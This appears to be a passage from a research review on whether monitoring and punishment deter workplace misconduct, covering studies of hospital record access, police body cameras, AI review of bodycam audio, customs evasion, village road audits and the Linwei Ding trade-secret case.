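When Paternoster and Iovanni took account of other influences, such as friends' offending, moral beliefs, parental supervision and the fear of losing friends' respect, the effects of certainty and severity of punishment were both so close to zero that chance could easily explain them. Friends' offending was the strongest predictor.

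Official punishment may still matter. If a pupil fears arrest mainly because it would upset friends, controlling for the friends' reaction removes part of the effect of arrest from the estimate. Paternoster and Iovanni acknowledge that official punishment may work by triggering informal disapproval, and that their results concern minor offences with light penalties. It is also uncertain whether findings about sixteen-year-olds' drinking apply to adults who could lose a career.

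An employer could easily use their method by surveying staff anonymously about what they expect to happen to someone who breaks a rule, then measuring violations over the following year. Clark and Hollinger's results would be much more persuasive with a second survey of the same employees.

Information-security researchers often try to avoid the problem of past conduct by describing a situation and asking respondents what they would do. This puts the behaviour after the belief, but someone who has already misused a system without consequences may both think detection unlikely and be willing to do it again. Respondents also may not do what they say they would, and they have just answered several questions about punishment, unlike most people facing a real temptation.

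Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used such scenarios and studies that measured specific behaviour, which is some reassurance about the scenarios. But if both kinds of study depend on what employees choose to report, their results could agree because they share the same bias.

### Detection without consequences

The fundraising experiment showed that staff may cheat more when checks stop. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) studied what happens when checks continue but punishment stops.

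Government nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan were often absent from their health centres. A non-governmental organisation began recording their attendance, and the district government agreed to penalise the worst absentees. The scheme was very effective at first, but after a few months the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they could be away without a penalty. Within about a year and a half, the scheme no longer had any effect.

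The initial improvement shows that the nurses could respond to a threat, so habit and impossible working conditions alone don't explain their later absence. The rise in exempt days suggests that they stopped responding because absence no longer led to a penalty. The novelty of the recording may also have worn off. A group of nurses recorded from the start without any threat of a penalty would have helped to separate the two explanations.

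The same thing could happen to session recording. In the earlier invented example, managers punished half of the cases that reached them, and the overall chance of punishment was 2%. If they punished only one case in twenty, the chance would fall to 0.2%, though an engineer inspecting the recording system would find nothing wrong with it.

A mild penalty that reliably follows may be enough to deter small offences, as the trial with unpaid fines suggests. In the restaurant study, flagged theft fell even though managers dismissed few servers, but a server whose manager mentions the missing money has already suffered a consequence. Callers at the fundraising company lost part of their bonus for each bad pledge that head office discovered.

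Managers can be understandably reluctant to punish people, because an investigation takes time, a good engineer is hard to replace, and dismissal can seem excessive for breaking a rule for convenience. If the only penalty is severe, managers may use it so seldom that staff stop expecting it, so raising severity can lower certainty. An employer could avoid this by having smaller penalties, such as a temporary loss of access, that managers would be willing to impose every time.

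### How soon punishment follows

In the NSI paper on perceptual deterrence, Tyler (2024) ranks celerity, the speed of punishment, above severity. There is much less direct evidence about celerity than about certainty or severity, partly because, as Nagin notes, it is difficult to measure.

One reason to expect faster punishment to deter more is that people discount future losses. A $100,000 loss four years away feels like about $41,000 today to someone who discounts each year by 20%, and like $89,000 to someone who discounts by 3%. Impatient people whom a long sentence fails to deter should therefore respond most to a quick penalty. Nagin and colleagues expected the same of callers with poor impulse control.

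Speed also has a practical value at work that it lacks in the criminal courts, because an employer cannot threaten to dismiss someone who has already left. Suppose an engineer copies a confidential design two weeks before leaving. If reviewers look at the session the next day, the company can confront the engineer, withhold a reference and perhaps recover the copy before anyone else has it. If they look a month later, the company can do little except sue or go to the police.

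Staff also learn less from a slow process. The fundraising callers received the results of checks every week and could connect a penalty with a particular pledge. An employee who hears nothing for a year after a violation has reason to think nobody noticed, even if an investigation is under way.

### The sentence of Linwei Ding

The recent prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, can be used to compare the punishment he faced under the law with the one a court imposed. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he began uploading confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account in about May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages. The documents described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them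 into a supercomputer. He was also working secretly with a Chinese technology company, and by early 2023 he had founded one of his own.

Police arrested Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after the first uploads. On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and seven counts of economic espionage, each with a maximum of 15, for a combined maximum of 175 years. The US Attorney said the jury had sent a clear message that such thefts would not go unpunished.

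On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all the espionage charges, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as saying the evidence did not prove that Ding had known or intended, at the time of the thefts, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven remaining counts still carried a combined maximum sentence of 70 years.

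On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range for the offence was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria also gave him two years of supervised release and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

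The sentence was about a tenth of the maximum for a single count, and longer than the standard range. Both comparisons are accurate, but they would give a potential thief very different ideas of the risk. Judges rarely add up the maximum for every count, so 175 years was never a realistic forecast. Someone who knew the standard range would have expected a far shorter sentence even before the trial.

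The outcome would still have been hard to predict from the facts of the theft. In August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

Ding also faces consequences besides prison. He has a criminal record, and a major American technology company seems unlikely to trust him with confidential work again. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network and that he is appealing his conviction. If the appeal succeeds, some of the formal punishment may disappear, but he will already have spent years defending himself.

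Ding received his sentence more than four years after the first uploads. In the meantime he had raised his profile as the head of a company and looked for investors, so the possible rewards came much sooner than the punishment.

Publicity about the case could show engineers at other AI companies that prosecutors pursue such thefts, but also that the prison sentence is under a year. It could therefore raise the perceived certainty of punishment while lowering its perceived severity. To find out whether it deterred anyone, researchers would need to know what punishment engineers expected before and after the sentence, and how many of them then committed thefts.

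## Whether staff believe that recorded misconduct will be found

Deterrence depends on how likely staff think they are to be caught, and staff on a recorded system rarely know how many of the recordings anyone reviews. Monitoring may therefore deter people who believe that every recording is reviewed, even if the company reviews almost none. It may also deter nobody, despite extensive review, if staff have never heard of anyone getting caught.

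### Four steps from recording to punishment

Monitoring can lead to punishment only if the system records the misconduct, a reviewer looks at the recording and recognises what it shows, and managers act on it.

A hypothetical company records every session and reviews 2% of them. Reviewers recognise misconduct in half of the offending sessions they look at, and managers act on 80% of the cases they receive. The chance that an offending session leads to punishment is 100% × 2% × 50% × 80%, or 0.8%. The table shows what the company would gain by improving one step at a time.

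| Change | Recorded | Reviewed | Recognised | Acted on | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 50% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Managers act on every case | 100% | 2% | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Reviewers miss nothing | 100% | 2% | 100% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Company reviews ten times as much | 100% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% |

If the company reviews 2% of sessions chosen at random, the chance of punishment cannot exceed 2%, even with perfect reviewers and consistent managers. If software chose the 2% instead and included 40% of the offending sessions, the chance would be 16% with no extra reviewing.

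The chance of being punished also depends on how often someone offends. It is 0.8% for a person who copies one file once, but at that rate per offence, a person who breaks a rule 50 times a year has about a one in three chance of being punished at least once.

Staff know about the recording if the employer has told them, and they may know that a colleague lost a job over recorded misconduct. But they don't see anyone review the recordings. If a reviewer watches a session and finds nothing wrong, the employee usually hears nothing, just as if nobody had watched.

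### Telling people that someone noticed

A hospital trial shows how much staff behaviour can change when an employer tells staff that it has detected their misconduct. In the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) compared 219 who received an email that night with 225 who received nothing. The email told employees that the hospital had identified that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation.

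Of the 219 staff who got the email, 4 (2%) improperly opened a record again before the end of July, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who did not get it. Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, an average of 3.6 each.

The email showed recipients that the hospital had recorded their access, checked it and understood it. They did not know whether managers would act on it. The hospital postponed all discipline until the end of the trial, then disciplined everyone it had identified. The warning therefore worked before anyone was formally punished, though fear of punishment presumably contributed. Seven months may have been too short for hospital staff to learn, as the Rajasthan nurses did, that violations were going unpunished.

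The hospital was monitoring both groups, so this very large effect came from sending employees proof of detection, not from the monitoring itself. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rule, so the trial cannot show how many other employees had left a record unopened because they thought someone would notice. An employer also cannot send proof of detection to people who have done nothing wrong.

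Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, as did all four in the warned group. Many of these employees were probably following the progress of one relative, colleague or acquaintance, and the email clearly interrupted that. There is much less evidence that it prevented anyone from opening a different patient's record, because the unwarned group did so only 13 times.

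Some recipients may not have known that the hospital prohibited staff from looking at the records of family members and friends without prior written authorisation, a rule that is easy to break with good intentions. Without a third group that received only a reminder of the rule, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from learning that someone had noticed the access.

There are reasons for caution about the report. Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" in their subtitle, but their methods section describes a random selection of the warned staff, as does the registry entry on Veeva, a site that lists clinical trials. If the hospital chose whom to warn, it might have chosen people who were less likely to reoffend. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which has nothing to do with the trial. The difference between 2% and 40% would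 be statistically significant under almost any reasonable test, but the mistake is a reason to trust the report less. Nick Culbertson, one of the three researchers, also headed Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

### Police cameras

Police officers who wear body cameras know they are being recorded, but most of the time they have no sign that anyone has watched the footage.

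*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) covers 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without, so most officers evidently kept to their assigned group. The researchers followed each district for about seven months.

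The cameras had no detectable effect on use of force or civilian complaints. Per 1,000 officers a year, those with cameras reported 74 more uses of force (95% confidence interval roughly −97 to 245) and received 57 more civilian complaints (roughly −23 to 137) than those without. A trial of this size should have detected a large calming effect.

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons why a real effect might not have appeared. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so some of the comparison group were filmed anyway. But force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived. Mobile phones and street cameras might already have made officers careful, but the researchers also found no effect at night, when there are fewer other cameras. Officers could have left their cameras off, but on 98% of days the department received at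 least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. Officers may also have got used to the cameras and forgotten them.

Reported use of force was also an imprecise measure of misconduct. Police use force lawfully as well as unlawfully, so a camera that deterred only unlawful force might barely change the total. The counts came from officers' own reports, so if the cameras led officers to report incidents they would once have left out, reported force could stay level while actual force fell. Yokum and colleagues thought it implausible that this had hidden a large effect.

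Results elsewhere vary. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, most of them American.

| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Use of force by officers | −6.8% | −19.5% to 7.9% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to 5.8% |
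| Assaults on officers and resistance to them | +15.9% | −4.9% to 41.3% |

Only the drop in complaints is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. People might complain less because officers treat them better, or because they know that a video would contradict an exaggerated story, and the studies cannot separate these explanations.

Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments give officers little choice about when to record, though they describe this as a possibility that needs more research. The four-step calculation would predict this effect, since an officer who can leave the camera off can reduce the chance of punishment to zero. In the surveys they cite, officers tended to like their cameras because they expected the video to protect them from false complaints. Staff who see a recording mainly as evidence in their favour will not feel much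 threatened by it.

### Footage that nobody watches

Most police departments can review only a fraction of the footage they record. ProPublica reports that most footage is stored without anyone watching it. Art Acevedo, then the police chief in Aurora, Colorado, told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that large departments typically review video only after a pursuit, a complaint or a use of force. An officer who is rude to a driver can reasonably expect that the department won't find out unless the driver complains.

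Some departments check videos at random. In Phoenix, a supervisor picks one video per officer each week, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of programme evaluations. If an officer there recorded as often as officers in Washington, about 8% of their videos would be checked. But the check is meant to establish whether officers turn their cameras on when they should, so supervisors may not be looking for much else.

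Misconduct found in a reviewed video does not always lead to discipline. An investigation by ProPublica and the New York Times found that departments had frequently failed to discipline or fire officers whose cameras documented abuse (described in The Marshall Project, 2023). ProPublica reports that department policy in Philadelphia bars supervisors from disciplining anyone on the basis of a spot check, so misconduct found only that way cannot lead to formal discipline, however many videos supervisors watch.

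The Washington trial compared officers with and without cameras but did not vary how much footage anyone reviewed, so it cannot show whether cameras have less effect than hoped because nobody watches the footage. A better test would give every officer a camera and review some officers' footage far more than others'.

### When software watches everything

Researchers have recently run that test with Truleo's AI software, which analyses the audio from every video and flags behaviour such as insults, profanity and failures to explain what is happening. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials in large American agencies. At the agency under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform, officers had significantly fewer interactions that the researchers classed as substandard. At the other, which had no outside oversight, officers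 had more interactions that were highly professional.

These appear to be the trials described in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), which Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led at the Aurora police department and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. According to an early summary reported by The Denver Post (2024), highly professional behaviour rose by 82% over six months in Richland County, and profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers. The journal article describes the findings more cautiously, as "mixed but positive".

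A trial in two smaller Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, produced weaker results. Over six months, officers whose footage went through the software were more likely to earn high ratings for professionalism, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. Some analyses of the two departments combined also showed a drop, but it was not reliably significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, which reports the trial, argues that cameras can improve officers' conduct only if officers believe someone will review the footage.

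On the whole this suggests that review matters, because these trials changed the reviewing and not the recording. But fear of detection may not be the only reason. NHPR reports that supervisors can use Truleo to send officers compliments with clips of their good work, so some may have responded to praise. In Arizona the software also rated professionalism, so officers could have raised their ratings by learning which phrases score well, but this problem doesn't affect the result on force.

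Reviewing everything also makes misconduct harder to recognize. In research on New York police stops described by the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, AI models distinguished stops that legally require reasonable suspicion from less intrusive encounters with about 72% to 91% accuracy. If software that is right 90% of the time checked 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contained misconduct, it would catch 9 cases and wrongly flag 999 innocent sessions. Managers who receive more than a hundred false alarms for every real case may soon stop acting on any alerts.

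Staff can also resist. ProPublica reports that at least two cities, Seattle and Vallejo, California, cancelled their Truleo contracts after a backlash from police unions. Aurora let its contract lapse months before the results came out.

### Warnings on a screen

A message on a login screen is a much cheaper way to influence what people believe. The best-known experiments on such messages involved intruders, not staff. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers solely for strangers to break into. Some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder was inside. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second 3,768 on 502.

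The warning shortened intrusions, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call this effect *restrictive deterrence*, in which the offender still commits the offence but limits it to reduce the risk. For repeated intrusions, the effect was weaker on computers with fast connections, which may have been worth more to the intruders.

A banner could have more or less effect on employees than on intruders. The intruders had no job to lose, and most of them probably felt sure that nobody could identify them, whereas employees log in under their own names. On the other hand, the intruders saw an unfamiliar warning in a place where they knew they didn't belong, while staff see the same banner every morning and soon stop reading it. Some intrusions may also have come from automated programs, in which case the average effect would understate the banner's effect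 on human readers.

According to START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Maimon thought his findings would apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

### How beliefs change with experience

Staff can compare what a banner claims with what happens to them and their colleagues. Research on how people make such comparisons comes mainly from young offenders. In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) used a model in which people start with an estimate of the risk and revise it after each offence. They found that people who commit one crime and are arrested raise their estimate of the chance of getting caught by 6.3% compared with people who get away with it. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, note that offenders who escape detection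 lower their estimates.

People also judge risk from other people's experience. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga studied high-risk young people in Denver and found that their perception of risk depended on their existing beliefs, their own experience of crime and arrest, and what they had observed of others. Such information probably spreads faster in a workplace, where colleagues can easily compare experiences, as the fundraising callers may have done.

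In a simple version of the model, detection raises an employee's estimate of the risk more when it comes early. Suppose an employee initially puts the risk at 10%, as if he or she had seen 10 violations and 1 of them had been detected. If the employer catches the employee's first violation, the estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. If the employee instead gets away with 20 violations, it falls to 1 in 30, or about 3%. Detection of the next violation then raises it only to 2 in 31, or about 6%, which is still below the initial 10%.

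The Chronicle of Social Change's *Deterrence Research is a Selling Point for Juvenile Justice Community Programs* reports that an arrest has the most potential to change the beliefs of young people who have not already got away with many offences. This gives employers a reason to review new staff and new systems heavily at first, and not to ignore small violations. An employee who copies a harmless file to an unapproved machine every week and never hears about it may conclude that more serious acts would also go undetected. However, the subjects were adolescents with serious criminal records, and professionals could revise their beliefs at a quite different speed.

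If people judge risk from experience, a burst of enforcement should lose its effect as they discover that the risk is lower than they feared. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or penalties. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns that had worked at first, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the police were still there. In the five cases with data from after the crackdown, however, the deterrence continued after the police presence ended, and in two of them it continued for longer than the crackdown had lasted.

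Sherman suggested that police take advantage of this by keeping crackdowns short and moving them between targets. Similarly, an employer with a fixed reviewing budget could review 24% of sessions in one month and none in the other eleven, instead of 2% all year. If staff needed several months to notice that the reviews had stopped, the same amount of work might deter more. Case studies are weak support for this, because police tend to launch a crackdown when crime is unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

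*Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, a later randomised test by Barnes, Williams and colleagues, including Sherman, reassigned 15 high-crime locations at random every day for 248 days, either to receive a targeted patrol or not. They concluded that police could best use the lasting effect by staying away for four days after the last day of patrol. This gap is much shorter than the months in the invented example. The fundraising callers also began to cheat more within a week of getting a clean report. Staff who regularly see evidence of checking may notice just as quickly when it stops, so a company that reviews in bursts would have to leave short and irregular gaps.

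### What to tell staff

An employer that wants to deter misconduct has to tell staff that it monitors them. It can also explain what the monitoring is for and what happens to people who break the rules, without revealing which sessions reviewers will look at. Phoenix does roughly this. An officer there can know that a supervisor will check one video this week, but not which one.

Unpredictable selection has a clear advantage over a fixed rule. If staff know that reviewers look only at very large transfers, anyone planning a theft will stay below that size. If reviewers also pick at random from all sessions, any session could be reviewed, even if they still mostly review the ones that look suspicious.

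Uncertainty about the chance of being caught may deter people. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* that ambiguity about the chance of detection in certain areas or for certain types of crime may make offenders think the risk is higher. On that view, a company that reviews 2% of sessions should not tell staff the figure, because those who had assumed 20% would then think the risk was lower.

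Conversely, staff may underestimate how much is reviewed. If they think nobody reviews anything when 20% is reviewed, the company is paying for deterrence it doesn't get. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of staff at one medical centre in Taiwan, recommends telling employees that the hospital monitors access to records. The more monitoring staff perceived, the less their intention to comply depended on how certain they thought punishment was. This may be because people who feel watched comply anyway, but the survey offers only slight support for that reading because it used a convenience sample and asked about intentions.

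Fairness is a better reason to tell staff more about how sessions are chosen for review. A supervisor with a grudge can review one person's sessions every week and claim they were chosen at random. Staff can't check this unless the employer explains how it draws the sample or lets someone they trust audit it. Disclosing the method weakens deterrence little, because knowing that a computer picks sessions at random doesn't help anyone predict which ones it will pick. Disclosure may also reduce the resentment that makes some monitored staff behave worse.

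Reports of past results are harder to judge. An employer could give staff regular evidence of review, much like the callers' weekly reports of bad pledges, by telling them every quarter how many sessions it had reviewed, how many violations it had found and what it had done about them, without naming anyone. But if the report lists two violations in a company where everyone knows of dozens, staff will conclude that most people get away with it. Publishing the true figures raises perceived certainty only if staff had guessed lower, so an anonymous survey of what they believe would help the employer decide whether to publish. An employer that is afraid to publish its review rate should probably review more sessions.

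Exaggerating the detection rate has little to recommend it, even apart from the dishonesty. If a company claims to detect every violation, a single undetected one disproves the claim. If it truthfully says that it detects one in five, an employee who commits five violations has about a one-in-three chance of getting away with all of them, so doing so would give the employee no good reason to doubt the stated rate.

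## Whether misconduct stops or moves to unmonitored channels

Staff who believe their employer reviews one system closely may still think nobody watches another. If they move their misconduct there, the employer's records will show an improvement while its losses stay the same. In the Philippines, stricter customs inspections displaced so much evasion that the total may not have fallen. Criminologists who study burglary and street crime usually find much less displacement. They find that crime also fell outside the area a measure covered about as often as they find that it moved there.

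### When switching is worthwhile

Whether someone switches depends on what the other route costs and how much they have at stake. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, modelled this choice for an importer who evades customs duties. Each method of evasion has a fixed cost, such as finding a supplier who will collude, and a variable cost that rises ever more steeply as the importer evades a larger share. In simplified notation, the net gain from a method is

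T × s − c × s² − F

where T is the duty the importer owes, s is the share evaded, c sets how steeply the variable cost rises, and F is the fixed cost. The importer does best by evading a share of T / 2c, for a net gain of T² / 4c − F. Stricter enforcement raises c, but only for the method it targets.

In an invented example, the familiar method has a c of $100,000 and no fixed cost. The alternative has a c of $80,000 but costs $10,000 to set up. The government then doubles c for the familiar method.

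| | Large importer | Small importer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty owed | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain from familiar method, before | $25,000 | $4,000 |
| Gain from familiar method, after | $12,500 | $2,000 |
| Gain from alternative | $21,250 | −$5,000 |
| Share evaded, before | 50% | 20% |
| Share evaded, after | 62.5% | 10% |

The small importer keeps using the familiar method and evades half as much as before. The large importer switches to the alternative and evades more than before, because the alternative has a lower variable cost once the importer has paid to set it up. With these numbers, switching saves money for anyone who owes more than about $73,000.

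Applied to a workplace, the model predicts that monitoring will stop more convenience violations than planned thefts. Someone who wants to save an hour won't spend a week finding another way to break the rule, but a determined insider might. What people do instead may also not be misconduct. If staff copy files to an unapproved machine because the approved one is slow, an employer can give them a harmless alternative by buying a faster approved machine.

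In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the related problem of jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as pupils' curiosity. When the tasks compete for the same time, a larger bonus for test scores makes the neglect worse. An employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of the others.

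An employee who wants a confidential document might take it from a server or ask a colleague for it. If either would work on its own, recording activity on the server makes asking the colleague more attractive. But if the employee has to search the server to learn which document to ask for, recording searches discourages both the search and the request, so misconduct can fall even where nobody is monitoring it. It can also fall there because staff don't know exactly where the monitoring ends and assume that it covers more than it does.

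### Calculating the net effect

To know whether monitoring reduced misconduct or only moved it, an employer has to count incidents in both monitored and unmonitored channels. Employers usually don't know the true number across all channels.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched channel | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Everywhere else | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Total | 120 | 95 | −25 |

Incidents in the watched channel fell by 40 (40%), but incidents elsewhere rose by 15, so total misconduct fell by 25 incidents (about 21%). If the monitoring caused the whole increase elsewhere, it displaced 15 of those 40 incidents.

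The assumption that all 15 extra incidents outside the watched channel are displacement needs checking. If such incidents rose from 20 to 25 at a similar company with no new monitoring, only 10 of the 15 look like displacement. The net effect would then be a reduction of 30 incidents, assuming the watched channel would otherwise have stayed at 100.

A count of incidents also gives each one equal weight, however much harm it does. If an incident in the monitored channel costs the company $1,000 and one elsewhere costs $4,000, total losses rise from $180,000 to $200,000 despite 25 fewer incidents. Employers therefore have more reason to worry about what people do after switching than about how many switch.

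Real companies are also least likely to detect misconduct in the channels they don't monitor. If this company notices a tenth of the incidents outside the monitored channel, it will know of 2 before the change and 3 or 4 afterwards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided this problem by measuring theft independently of the auditors. His experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800 for infrastructure. After the programme awarded the money but before construction began, the study team told 283 villages that the government's audit agency would audit their project. In the other 325, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

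Olken expected some diffusion of benefits, because officials might worry that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would come to theirs too. To keep this from distorting the comparison, he randomly assigned audits to whole subdistricts instead of single villages.

When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate the quantity of materials, while the team surveyed local suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate each road's cost, then subtracted that estimate from the village's reported spending to get what he called missing expenditure. Because some material is lost during any construction, he built test roads to find out how much, and adjusted the measure so that an honestly run project would score zero.

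On average, 24% of spending was missing. The announced audits reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. Less money went missing from both materials and labour. But project officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which Olken treats as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption replaced another.

Hiring relatives is a fairly mild kind of displacement. The village had to account for every rupiah, so the engineers' measure would have included any theft that officials moved from materials to wages, and the eight-point reduction in theft is already net of any such move. The measure doesn't pick up the hiring of relatives, because no money is missing, but the village may still get a day's work for a day's wage. Officials who expected an audit might also have wanted workers they could trust, for honest or dishonest reasons. It would take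 a lot of favouritism to cancel out the reduction in theft.

Nearly 20% of spending was still missing in villages where an audit was practically certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than evidence that would prove a crime. But they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials risked public embarrassment even when prosecution was unlikely.

Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers. In some villages, the team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. The invitations substantially reduced missing spending on labour but not on materials, which made up about three-quarters of the total. Villagers had a direct interest in whether officials paid the wages they reported, and much less reason to check how much gravel went into the road.

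In *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that encouraging villagers to take part had a large effect on missing spending where there was no audit, but no effect where there was one. They argue that credible monitoring from above can make citizens less likely to keep watch themselves. The audits may also have prevented the theft that villagers would otherwise have stopped.

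If their explanation is right, a company could weaken one safeguard by installing another. Colleagues who know that the security team records every session may feel that odd behaviour is no longer their responsibility. Channels that the recording doesn't cover would then be less protected than before, even if nobody deliberately moved their misconduct there.

### Customs inspections in the Philippines

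Yang tested his model on a change in Philippine customs policy. The government had hired private inspectors to check the value and tariff class of imports before they left certain countries. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, and importers exploited the exemption to avoid duty. In May 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500, and in November to $500, both times without warning.

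Only imports from nine countries needed these inspections during the 28 months that Yang studied, from November 1989 to February 1992. Yang compared them with imports from all other countries in a difference-in-differences estimate.

The stricter rule reduced use of the exemption, but 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries shifted to duty-exempt export processing zones. Yang could not reject the possibility that total evasion had stayed the same, though the estimate was imprecise and also compatible with a modest fall. The government had clearly gained much less than it would seem from the exemption figures alone.

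Yang found more displacement among products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, as the model predicts for importers with more to gain from evading duty. If importers had only wanted to avoid the delay of an inspection, the tariff on their goods should have made no difference.

People can also switch offences when the first becomes less profitable, without any change in monitoring. *Displacing corruption* studied a tariff cut that reduced what importers gained from evading tariffs. It found that bribes paid to customs officials for help with evasion fell by 60%, but officials still wanted the income, and other kinds of bribery partly made up for the fall. The average bribe per transaction rose by 70%, and officials extorted firms more often and colluded with them less.

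### Coins and punctuality

Monitoring can also affect conduct that does not substitute for the monitored offence. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the accuracy of their work. Monitoring improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of all the students stole, and monitoring had no detectable effect on theft.

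Belot and Schröder favour the explanation that monitored students were late because they were retaliating against an employer who seemed to distrust them. The extra time needed for careful work does not seem to explain the lateness, since the students were also less punctual under mild penalties, which had not made their work more accurate.

Lateness is a minor harm if the monitoring prevents something serious, and the students did not retaliate by stealing more. But so few students stole that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on theft. The result is useful mainly as a warning about what to measure, because an employer who looked only at accuracy under harsh penalties would have called the monitoring a success.

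### Evidence from crime prevention

Criminologists have checked for displacement far more often than workplace researchers have. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular offences harder or riskier through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for effects outside the target. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, where crime outside the target also falls, appeared in 27%.

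Guerette and Bowers could compare crime in the target area with crime nearby in 13 of the studies. Where crime had moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area. An earlier review by René Hesseling (1994) found some displacement in 33 of 55 studies, but complete displacement in none. The two reviews conflict less than their percentages suggest, because Hesseling counted whole studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, several of which could come from one study.

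These reviews are good evidence that offenders do not always find another way to offend, but weaker evidence of how much crime moves. A simple count of tests for displacement gives a test involving ten burglaries the same weight as one involving a thousand. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement in neighbouring streets, where the police already keep comparable records, so they can miss an offender who travels across town or takes up fraud.

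Yang acknowledged that most earlier studies had found little displacement. He argued that displacement can still be large when enforcement targets only one of several methods, as it did for the importers he studied. They were already running businesses, and each could learn a new method once and use it for many shipments. By contrast, a burglar who relies on knowing one neighbourhood may have no equally good alternative.

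Monitoring probably displaces some employee misconduct but not all of it, with more displacement where the stakes are high. Employees know the workplace well and have legitimate access to much of it, so switching to an unmonitored channel may take them little effort. But most of them have little to gain from misconduct.

In the restaurant study, the software flagged only certain kinds of theft, so servers could have switched to other kinds. But if they had simply done that, the rise in recorded sales would be hard to explain. Any theft that departing servers committed at their next job would also be displacement, but the study could not detect it.

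The hospital trial of warning emails is less informative because the monitoring covered every patient's record, so staff had no unwatched record to move to. An employee who was still curious could have asked a colleague about the patient instead.

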